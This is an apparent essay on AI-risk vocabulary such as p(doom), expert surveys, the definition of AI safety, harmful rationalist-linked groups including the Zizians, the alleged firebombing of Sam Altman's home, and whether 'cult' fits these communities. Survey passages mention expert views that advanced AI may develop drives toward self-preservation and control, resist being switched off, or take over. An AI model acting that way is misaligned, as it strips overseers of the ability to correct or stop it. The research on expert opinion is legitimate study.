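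A term can also set an agenda. "Existential risk" puts asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI under one heading, so donors can compare them and universities can found centres to study them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that ethics critics object to the resulting priorities. But people can accept that a named problem is real without giving it priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers were shown Russell's summary of the alignment problem, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half rated the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems, but most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

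"Doomer" is the clearest insult of the six. Field lists it with "accelerationist" as name-calling, and critics' labels such as TESCREAL can serve the same purpose. *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes how, once opponents have grouped everyone who worries about AI as "doomers", one person's bad argument becomes a reason to dismiss them all.

### Two people who both say 10%

Suppose Ana and Ben each put their p(doom) at 10%. Ana means the chance that AI kills everyone by 2035. Ben means the chance that people die out or permanently lose control of their future this century, if someone builds a superintelligence.

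Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build one this century, and he sees no such danger otherwise. His overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.6 × 10%, or 6%. He expects people to survive half of these catastrophes but lose all power, which leaves 3% for extinction. He thinks a third of the extinctions would happen by 2035, which leaves 1%. So Ben's answer to Ana's question is 1%, a tenth of hers, although both said 10%.

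People can also give different figures when they expect the same future. A commenter on King's post imagined one person who says 90%, meaning the chance that people lose control, and another who says 5%, meaning the chance of extinction. The two argue even though both expect people to lose control and survive.

Published lists of p(doom) figures don't show these differences. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI would take over. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said his own impression was above 50%, but that he would lower it to 10–20% after allowing for other people's views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives about 50% for each man, in a range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Hinton's higher figure is the better one to use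 in an average of experts, because the lower one already includes other experts' opinions and would count them twice.

### How wording changed the answers

Surveys can specify the event and the date, but their wording still matters. Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

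| Cause named in the question | People who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The higher median came from the narrower question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have given consistent answers. The 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance, and the same two questions had also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a specific cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine.

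The researchers' dates for AGI varied far more. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance of doing so for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how the questions were worded.

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues casts more doubt on such numbers. They gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Those graduates put the existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than others did. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she knows of only one such result, and that a researcher who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply is a fair defence of the claim that many AI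 researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives little reason to trust the difference between 5% and 10%.

AI Impacts accepts the criticism that the survey's questions combined extinction with disempowerment, so headlines about a 5% chance of extinction went beyond the data. Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. This criticism is weaker, because the invitation did not mention risk, and people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

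All these figures record opinion in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In February 2026, 59 people at the summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were mostly leaders in the AI-risk community, so their median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and they too interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, experts and superforecasters disagreed partly about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those with lower estimates treated the other main causes of catastrophe as separate risks,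 while others thought AI would be involved in everything.

### Whether people who know the terms worry more

A survey by Field tested whether AI experts know the community's vocabulary and whether those who do are more concerned about AI risk. It went to 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers.

A third of respondents to Field's survey had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence. It was true of 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Instrumental convergence was known well or fairly well by 21%, which Field's abstract incorrectly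 gives as the share who had heard of it.

The survey's other results make these gaps less striking. More than 40% of the experts were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields, two established ideas in machine learning. About half agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some experts must have accepted something close to the conclusion of "instrumental convergence" without knowing the term.

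Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, although Field describes the general link between familiarity and concern as strong.

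Learning could explain the link, because someone who follows the argument about the train scheduler has a reason to doubt the off switch. Self-selection could explain it equally well. People who already worry about AI read LessWrong and pick up its terms, while those who find the worry silly stop after one article. The two can also reinforce each other, when mild concern leads someone to read more and the reading deepens it. The ten or so safety researchers make the link even harder to interpret, since they know the terms through their jobs and were by far the most worried group.

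Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short, ordinary news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is evidence against the idea that a brief explanation is enough to change an expert's mind, but much weaker evidence about the effect of months of study. Field could also easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 for each text. *The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety arguments. Researchers could test that claim by offering a full course to a random half of the experts who apply for it, then comparing the two halves a year later.

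### Who belongs to "AI safety"

Field had to decide who counted as an AI safety researcher, and a different definition would have brought in different people. Most of the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a broad, harm-based definition of AI safety, which covers any work to reduce harm from AI, with two narrower ones. A catastrophe-based definition includes only work on very large dangers, chiefly from future systems. An engineering definition includes work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how often each will happen.

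The catastrophe-based definition excludes studies of biased hiring software. A philosopher's argument that advanced AI agents would seek power fits both the catastrophe-based and harm-based definitions, but not the engineering definition, because the argument involves no engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would endorse the harm-based definition if asked, but in practice follow the catastrophe-based one. The choice of definition affects what newcomers must read, who wins grants and whom governments invite as experts. In February 2025, for example, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

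Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the harm-based definition. They argue that it explains what unites subjects as different as software testing and theories of power-seeking, and that policymakers would prevent more harm if they heard from people who study all kinds of it. They concede that it leaves out some of what ethics researchers do, such as asking whether a company has the right to make decisions about people's lives. A broad definition would not settle priorities either, because a donor who cares most about extinction would still need a narrower term to choose between projects.

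### Precision and its costs

Defenders of jargon can point out that every technical field needs it, and that even a crude number can reveal a real disagreement. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, and the gap helps explain why they want such different policies.

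Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36% of children died before age six. Anyone could check his calculation against the same records. Nobody has records of civilisations that built a superintelligence, so a p(doom) of 12% can make a guess look like a measurement. AI Impacts answers that governments have to act on guesses about AI, and that it is better to state them openly. That is a good reason to ask for estimates, but not to take their exact values seriously.

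Jargon can also hide a weak premise. The phrase "solving alignment" suggests a technical problem with a final answer, and leaves out the question of whose values a machine should follow. A speaker can call the evidence for a claim an infohazard and withhold it, so listeners cannot tell whether the evidence is dangerous or just weak. Secrecy is sometimes right, as with instructions for making a virus, but it requires listeners to trust the speaker.

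The vocabulary also creates difficulties for newcomers. Field cites interviews by Vael Gates with about 100 AI researchers, who preferred technical material written by people in their own field to philosophical arguments. For general audiences, King recommends leaving out the probabilities and just saying that AI is risky.

Rationalists have their own remedy, which Yudkowsky described in 2008. When a word causes confusion, the people arguing "taboo" it and say what they mean without it. Ana and Ben would each have to name an event, a date and any conditions, and would quickly discover that they disagree.

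## Harmful small groups and acts of violence

For most people who take up rationalist ideas, the ideas affect how they argue, what they worry about or which career they choose. In a few small groups, members reorganised their whole lives around them, and people came to serious harm. The best-known cases are Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians. Much of what outsiders know about life inside these groups comes from *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025), an article in the magazine Asterisk. For the article, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with these and similar groups.

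### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 as an independent institute, hoping to improve the world by first understanding the human mind. Many of its early staff were rationalists. They worked on Connection Theory, a general account of how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together, and drew charts of individual minds. In "belief reporting", a person resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. People tried to live by the results, so someone who was only irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

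When Leverage's researchers noticed that Connection Theory left a lot out, they turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. Some came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many later decided that the occult was a real way to influence the unconscious. In some teams, people had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to get groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

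The harm at Leverage was mostly psychological. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour "debugging" session, then lie awake with panic attacks from her own session. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. Researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and mail, so some felt helpless after they left. Other members had fairly ordinary jobs. Teams with practical goals, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve, tended to be healthier. But each team kept its research secret from the others, so the healthier teams could not act as a check on the rest.

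### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. Its leader, Brent Dill, drew its philosophy partly from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game in which magicians change reality through belief. Members hoped this philosophy would free them from social convention and let them take charge of their lives. They thought Dill understood it best, which gave him a lot of power over them.

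Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist and reports accounts of sexual violations and of pressure to take drugs. One interviewee thought Dill's cynicism did even more damage. Dill taught that everyone is selfish and self-deceiving, and he attributed hidden motives to whatever outsiders did, until members struggled to trust anyone. Another member remembered the camp more warmly. He had been stuck in a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of construction, and he found he could lead a dozen people well for sixteen hours a day. Brennan mentions no court case over either Black Lotus or Leverage, so these accounts rest on the word of people who were there.

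### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for the people around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the Bay Area in the mid-2010s. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. They thought one half of the brain could sleep while the other stayed awake, and they argued for a version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened. They fell out with mainstream rationalists. In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a retreat of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning workshops.

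Investigators have linked the Zizians to six deaths. In November 2022, prosecutors say, members attacked Curtis Lind, their landlord in Vallejo, California. Lind survived and one of the group died. On 31 December, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a member, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind, the main witness in the case over the first attack, was stabbed to death on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Vermont, and the agent David Maland and a passenger, Felix Bauckholt, who belonged to the group, died in a shootout.

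PBS's *Leader of Zizians cultlike group linked to 6 killings ordered held* describes how investigators connect these events. Maximilian Snyder, who is charged with killing Lind, had applied for a marriage licence with Teresa Youngblut, the driver in Vermont. A person of interest in the Pennsylvania deaths had bought the guns in the car. That person is Michelle Zajko, the daughter of the couple who died in Pennsylvania, but prosecutors had not charged her with killing them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026).

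The prosecutions have moved slowly. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail and none had gone to trial. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) described a hearing for Youngblut that September as the first in more than a year. The judge said she was no longer willing to leave the sharing of evidence unsupervised. LaSota's lawyer told a federal judge in Maryland that his client could not follow proceedings and had equated being a fugitive with being transgender, Courthouse News reported. The judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation, according to The Banner. LaSota wanted to represent herself, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she will.

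| Case | Defendants | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Two members | Awaiting trial, January 2026 | WTOP News |
| Deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko, 2022 | None | Michelle Zajko a person of interest, January 2026 | WTOP News |
| Killing of Lind, 2025 | Snyder | Awaiting trial, February 2026 | The Independent |
| Killing of Maland, 2025 | Youngblut | Not-guilty plea; possible death penalty; next hearing set for 23 November 2026 | Keays |
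| False statement to a Vermont gun dealer | Michelle Zajko | No filings after the complaint, February 2026 | The Independent |
| Trespass, gun and drug charges, Maryland state court | LaSota, Michelle Zajko, Daniel Blank | Trial postponed from February to June 2026 | The Independent |
| Gun charge, Maryland federal court | LaSota | LaSota to represent herself, November 2026 | Fenton |

The facts of the Vermont shooting are also in dispute. Agents said they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, and that Youngblut fired without warning. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports that Youngblut's lawyer disputed this in a court filing. He wrote that agents already knew the visa was valid, and that more than thirty minutes into the stop they decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling".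 The shooting started only after that. A defence lawyer has a reason to cast doubt on the agents, but he drew on evidence the government had handed over. The filing does not settle who fired first or why.

### What an insider gained and lost

Brennan knew some of the interviewees personally, including former partners, former clients and the father of a child's friend. People who distrust reporters spoke frankly to someone they knew. As a rationalist, Brennan could also follow the jargon and ask what members did all day, and the answers are the most useful part of the article.

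This closeness also makes the account less reliable. Ten people found through one person's contacts are not a representative sample, and a writer who will see them again socially may go easy on them. Brennan also leaves some groups unnamed for privacy, so readers cannot check how many there are or how bad they were. The evidence on the Zizians is thinnest, because the group has no former members to interview. Brennan admits that any account of what happened inside the group is speculative, yet says there is "unequivocal" evidence that its members turned to violence because of their decision theory. No court has yet established who was responsible for which acts.

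### How the groups went wrong, according to Brennan

Brennan's explanation begins with Yudkowsky's Sequences, which imply that readers who learn to think better can become brilliant and happy and help decide humanity's future. Some readers come to the community hoping that an authority will remake them and give them a part in saving the world, but they find ordinary people who know some statistics and a few therapy techniques. They are then a willing audience for a leader who still promises the full transformation. Brennan says Yudkowsky himself has shown little interest in leading such a group.

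Many of those who joined were also out of work, mentally ill, struggling with Bay Area rents, or transgender and cut off from their families. Such people are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. But hardship does not fully explain the harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed just as strongly that the future depended on him. The community helped him learn useful skills, and he became less depressed and more settled.

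Brennan gives most weight to the beliefs themselves. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning people who notice what a belief implies and act on it. This is risky when the belief is false, especially if the person is relying on somebody else's reasoning. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, said rationalists do leave their thinking to others, "but not to the typical authorities".

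The Zizians' decision theory is an example of a respectable argument going wrong. Yudkowsky and others had studied how to choose a policy when other people can predict it. If everyone knows that a person never gives in to threats, nobody gains by threatening them. The argument depends on the other side making that prediction. Suppose giving in does 1 unit of harm and a fight does 50. Always fighting is the better policy only if it prevents more than 98% of threats. A landlord who wants his rent, or an agent who stops a car, knows nothing about the other person's decision theory, so the policy prevents few threats and leads to fights.

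Brennan argues that beliefs mattered more than control by a leader, noting that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. But Snyder's plan to marry Youngblut suggests that he had close ties to at least one other member, so social pressure remains a possible explanation.

Harmful and harmless groups differed most clearly in their daily routines. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. People from Benton House remembered writing a novel, playing games and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. The Center for Applied Rationality also works on psychology, but it mostly tests its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they have a goal in the outside world at which they can visibly fail. This is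 plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, since a group that is already falling apart will spend more time discussing itself.

These sessions were harder to refuse because the stakes seemed high. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so almost any sacrifice to cure him seemed worthwhile. Fear about AI can have a similar effect. Someone who expects human extinction but lacks the skills for safety research may join any project that promises to help, or spend years trying to fix the personal failings that seem to prevent them from contributing.

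Isolation then removed the people who might have objected. When a follower complained about Dill's behaviour, Dill consulted several others and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the complainer. This works even for a leader with little support. If each of four followers has a 30% chance of siding with him, there is a 76% chance that at least one will, and the complainer hears only from that one. The converts Lofland and Stark studied in the 1960s likewise had daily contact with believers and few close ties outside the group.

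To address these causes, Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the community, and distrust any long chain of reasoning that justifies hurting someone. Brennan also advises the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and not to treat people without one as failures.

### Insecurity and the departure of moderates

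A rival explanation appeared on effective altruism's online forum after the collapse of FTX. Its author, who gave it no more than even odds of being right, thought most people would do extreme things under enough social pressure, whatever they believed at the start. In this account, the group needs a demanding standard, such as helping as many people as possible, and members who are unsure of their place. The members compete to prove their devotion. Those who find the competition excessive leave, which makes the remaining group more extreme on average and raises the standard again.

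Departures can raise a group's average devotion even when nobody becomes more devoted. In a hypothetical group, five members have devotion scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and anyone more than 2.5 points below the average feels out of place and leaves. The average is 5, so the member with a score of 1 leaves. This raises the average to 6, so the member with a score of 3 leaves too, and the average rises to 7. The member with a score of 5, who was average at the start, is now the least devoted person in the group and has a strong reason to do more.

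This account explains FTX better than Brennan's does, since FTX handled real money and nobody there believed they were fighting demons. It fits Leverage less well. According to Brennan, Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who were doing badly from team to team, so it kept people who, on this account, should have left. The account also cannot explain why one group ends in fraud and another in a knife attack, because it treats the content of the beliefs as almost interchangeable. The two explanations are compatible, since pressure to prove one's devotion may affect how extreme members' actions become, and the group's ideas may affect what form those actions take.

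### Whether rationalists have unusually many such groups

Nobody has shown that rationalists have produced a surprising number of these groups, although the title of Brennan's article implies it. Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen", but nobody knows how many rationalists there are. Six groups would be 1.2 per thousand people if there were 5,000 rationalists, and 0.12 per thousand if there were 50,000.

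The count of six is also uncertain. It includes some groups that Brennan says caused no harm beyond bad opinions. The Zizians had turned against other rationalists, and insiders disagree about whether early Leverage belonged more to rationalism or to effective altruism. The number is also small enough that a community with a true average of four or nine such groups could fairly easily have ended up with six by chance.

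A researcher would then need a comparison rate, and no sound one exists. The general American population is a poor comparison, because the Bay Area has attracted experimental communities since the 1960s and young people far from home join more groups of every kind. A fair test would count harmful groups the same way in, for example, Bay Area start-ups, meditation centres and political collectives. Rationalists might still look worse than they are, because they publish long accounts of their own failures. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that their dysfunction is more interesting than other people's but no greater.

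No court has found that Zizians killed Lind, Maland and both Zajkos. If they did, the four killings over fifteen years would give a rationalist community of 5,000 people a homicide rate of about 5.3 per 100,000 a year, close to the American average. For a community of 50,000, the rate would be about 0.5. The average is a lenient standard for people who are mostly well educated. But all four killings would come from one tiny group, and these figures are not evidence that rationalists in general are violent.

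### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, prosecutors say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) describes video that appears to show him hitting the glass doors with a chair. According to the federal complaint, he told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene on him, along with a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and, prosecutors say, listed the names and addresses of AI executives.

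Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. Together with a charge of attempted criminal threats, these carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) adds two federal charges, for damaging property with explosives and for possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes homemade firebombs. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have been an accomplice.

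His lawyer, Diamond Ward, has said prosecutors inflated a vandalism case to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking that for the time being. The court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

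There is little evidence linking him to campaigners. Ward said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures to address the danger of AI", and he gave an interview to a podcast about AI before the attack. He evidently shared the campaigners' fear and talked about it in public, as many thousands of people do, but neither fact shows that an organisation encouraged him.

PauseAI and Stop AI, the protest groups most likely to attract someone with his views, both publicly reject violence. These statements are weak evidence, since any group would want to distance itself from a firebombing. There is better evidence for Stop AI, which in November 2025 cut ties with one of its co-founders and warned the police about him. It accused him of assaulting another member and renouncing non-violence.

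### Whether apocalyptic talk breeds violence

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk and accept more extreme remedies. Islamic State and white supremacist groups have used such beliefs to recruit and to excuse brutality. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", justified nearly twenty years of bombings as a way to save people from industrial technology. Abrams thinks talk of AI doom, much of it from the industry's leaders, now has a similar effect, and cites Moreno-Gama and the Zizians as examples.

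The Zizians are a poor example of ideas about AI risk leading to violence. Abrams writes that LaSota came to embrace violence as a way to stop AI, but none of the victims from outside the group was an AI developer. They were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent. Two Zizians also died. Moreno-Gama's alleged choice of target fits the argument much better. If the court accepts that he was psychotic, these ideas could still have influenced him, because people in a psychotic state often build their delusions from ideas they have met elsewhere. But his case would then be weak evidence about how healthy people respond to the same ideas.

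Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of these roughly 100 million adults attack anyone, so the belief alone predicts very little. Even so, if one believer in ten million turned violent because of what they had heard, there would be ten attackers. Researchers could hardly detect or rule out an effect that small, and people tend to blame whichever speech they already disliked. Altman suggested that a critical profile in the New Yorker might have played a part in the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026), though he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

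A sincere warning is not incitement. Under American law, speech is incitement only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A scientist who thinks a technology could kill everyone and asks for a treaty meets neither condition. A rule against warnings that might lead a listener to violence would also silence true warnings about epidemics or the climate. Abrams wants AI leaders to discuss risks openly in sober, factual language. That is reasonable advice about exaggeration, but it is little help to someone who has weighed the evidence and sincerely expects a catastrophe.

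Such speakers can still choose their words with the rare dangerous listener in mind, for example by criticising companies without presenting individual executives as murderers. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are things a person should not do, such as murder, even when an argument for doing them seems very good. Speakers can also explain that violence would not achieve its aim. OpenAI would continue without Altman, its rivals would continue even if OpenAI closed, and the campaign for a pause would lose much of the public support it needs.

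## Whether "cult" or "religion" describes these communities

Most people would readily call the Zizians or Leverage Research a cult. Some critics use the word for rationalists in general, and others say that belief in AGI, whether hopeful or fearful, has become a religion. In everyday speech, "cult" is an accusation as well as a description. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (Barker, 2014) lists what people usually take it to imply, including fraud, sexual abuse, brainwashing and perhaps mass suicide. Barker, a sociologist, points out that researchers can't find out whether a group abuses its members if their definition already assumes it does. This is one reason scholars of religion have tended to prefer the term "new religious movement" since the 1970s. Another fairly neutral term is "high-demand group", meaning one that asks for much of its members' time, loyalty and private life.

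The term "new religious movement" is also hard to apply, because nobody agrees on what counts as religious. Barker accepts a broad test from the theologian Paul Tillich, under which a religion answers questions of ultimate concern, such as what the purpose of life is. This test includes the Raelians, a UFO group who call themselves an atheistic religion, and could also include many political movements. She counts a movement as new if most of its members are converts rather than the children of members. Dawson, in *Cults and New Religious Movements*, likewise finds little consensus about what a cult is.

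### Sects and cults in sociology

Stark and Bainbridge (1979), in *Of Churches, Sects, and Cults*, tried to define these terms exactly. Their definition of religion required supernatural assumptions. In their scheme, a sect breaks away from an established religious body but keeps to its tradition, while a cult follows a tradition that is new to the surrounding society, either invented by its members or brought from abroad. *Cults and Sects*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of Western Hare Krishnas, who count as a cult because the Western public sees Hinduism itself as outside the mainstream. The same devotees would not be a cult in India. The classification therefore depends on how familiar a tradition is, not on how a group treats its members.

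Stark and Bainbridge later divided cults by how much they involve their followers. According to *New Religious Movements* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, an audience cult has almost no organisation, because its followers only consume what it offers. A client cult provides services to people who otherwise live as before. A cult movement tries to meet all of its members' spiritual needs.

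The rationalist community contains people at each of these levels. Most only read the blogs, some pay for a workshop, and a small number get their friends, housing and income from other members. A critic who has met only the last group and a defender who has met mainly readers can both accurately describe what they saw. Strictly speaking, though, none of these categories applies, because rationalists make no supernatural assumptions. They expect a superintelligence to be a machine that obeys the laws of physics.

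The same encyclopedia entry describes Roy Wallis's distinction between "world-affirming" movements, which help people succeed in ordinary society, and "world-rejecting" ones, which regard society as corrupt and doomed. Accelerationists clearly affirm the world of markets and technology. The AI-risk community is harder to classify because some of its members think civilisation may soon end, but respond by taking jobs in companies and government rather than withdrawing from society.

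### Lifton on thought reform

In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied what pressure does to people by interviewing Westerners and Chinese who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communists' programme of political re-education. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) lists eight themes he found in the programme and offers them as criteria for judging "any environment", religious or not. In a passage that Apologetics Index reproduces, he writes that under such conditions even a scientific organisation becomes "little more than an exclusive cult".

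Many of Lifton's interviewees had been prisoners, whereas members of new religions can usually leave, and most do so fairly soon. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports that social scientists have largely rejected coercion as an explanation of why people join. Lifton's themes are still useful as a list of pressures to look for, as long as nobody treats a match as proof of brainwashing.

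The criteria fit some communities around AI much better than others. Former members of Leverage Research have said more about daily life inside it than former members of any other harmful small group. Departing OpenAI staff have complained more publicly than staff leaving any other AI company.

| Criterion | Rationalist community | Leverage Research | OpenAI | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
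| Supernatural assumptions (Stark and Bainbridge) | No | Yes, among some later members | No | No |
| Split from an older body, or new tradition (Stark and Bainbridge) | New, with transhumanist roots | Offshoot of rationalism and effective altruism | Neither | New, in opposition to effective altruism |
| Tension with society (Stark and Bainbridge) | Moderate | High | Low | Low |
| Level of involvement (Stark and Bainbridge) | Mostly audience, with a committed core | Close to a cult movement | Employment | Audience |
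| Milieu control: the group controls what members hear and say (Lifton) | No, though some share homes and employers | Partly: shared housing and secretive teams | Partly: limits on what staff publish | No |
| Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events that seem spontaneous (Lifton) | No | Belief in magic, but no evidence of staging | No | No |
| Demand for purity: members must strive for perfection (Lifton) | Weak: some never feel good enough | Partly: long sessions to repair the mind | No | No |
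| Cult of confession: members must reveal their faults (Lifton) | Weak: people choose to publish their mistakes | Yes: "belief reporting" | No | No |
| Sacred science: doctrine is both beyond question and scientific (Lifton) | Partly: admired texts that members dispute | Partly: a general theory of the mind, later amended | Weak: a grand mission, with open dissent | Partly: a duty derived from physics |
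| Loading the language: stock phrases end thought (Lifton) | Partly: heavy jargon, and a custom of replacing it | Yes: "demons", "debugging" | Weak | Yes: "doomer" |
| Doctrine over person: theory overrides a member's own experience (Lifton) | No general pattern | Yes: people left partners because of a "report" | No evidence | No evidence |
| Dispensing of existence: the group decides who deserves to exist (Lifton) | No | No evidence | No | Weak: one leading supporter likens delay to murder |

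Leverage matches far more of Lifton's themes than the rationalist community does. Most of these groups share the theme of jargon, which on its own is poor evidence of anything sinister. Counting the matches would also be misleading, because Lifton set no number at which a group becomes totalist, and one severe form of control can do more harm than five mild ones.

The evidence behind the columns is also uneven. People who lived in Leverage described its private sessions to a reporter they knew, while most of what outsiders know about accelerationists comes from their posts. Ordinary employment can make leaving expensive too. OpenAI used to require departing staff to refrain from criticizing the company or risk losing their shares, which gave it a stronger hold over them than a rationalist blog has over its readers.

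Barker offers a looser list of traits to look for in a new movement: enthusiastic converts from an unusual section of the population, often a charismatic leader who is accountable to nobody, a sharp division of the world into good and bad, distrust from outsiders, and rapid change. The Western movements that became visible in the 1970s particularly attracted young, well-educated, white, middle-class people, much as effective altruism has. But a technology start-up could have almost all of these traits, and Barker warns that no activity is typical of new religions and absent from old ones.

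### The comparison with religion

Scholars who compare these beliefs with religion make a more interesting case than those who argue over "cult", because they ask how the beliefs are organised. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The ancient writers felt alienated from a world of suffering and decay. They expected a perfect world to replace it, which people would enter in purified bodies. In Kurzweil and Moravec's version, history leads to a world of machine intelligence, which people enter by copying their minds into computers.

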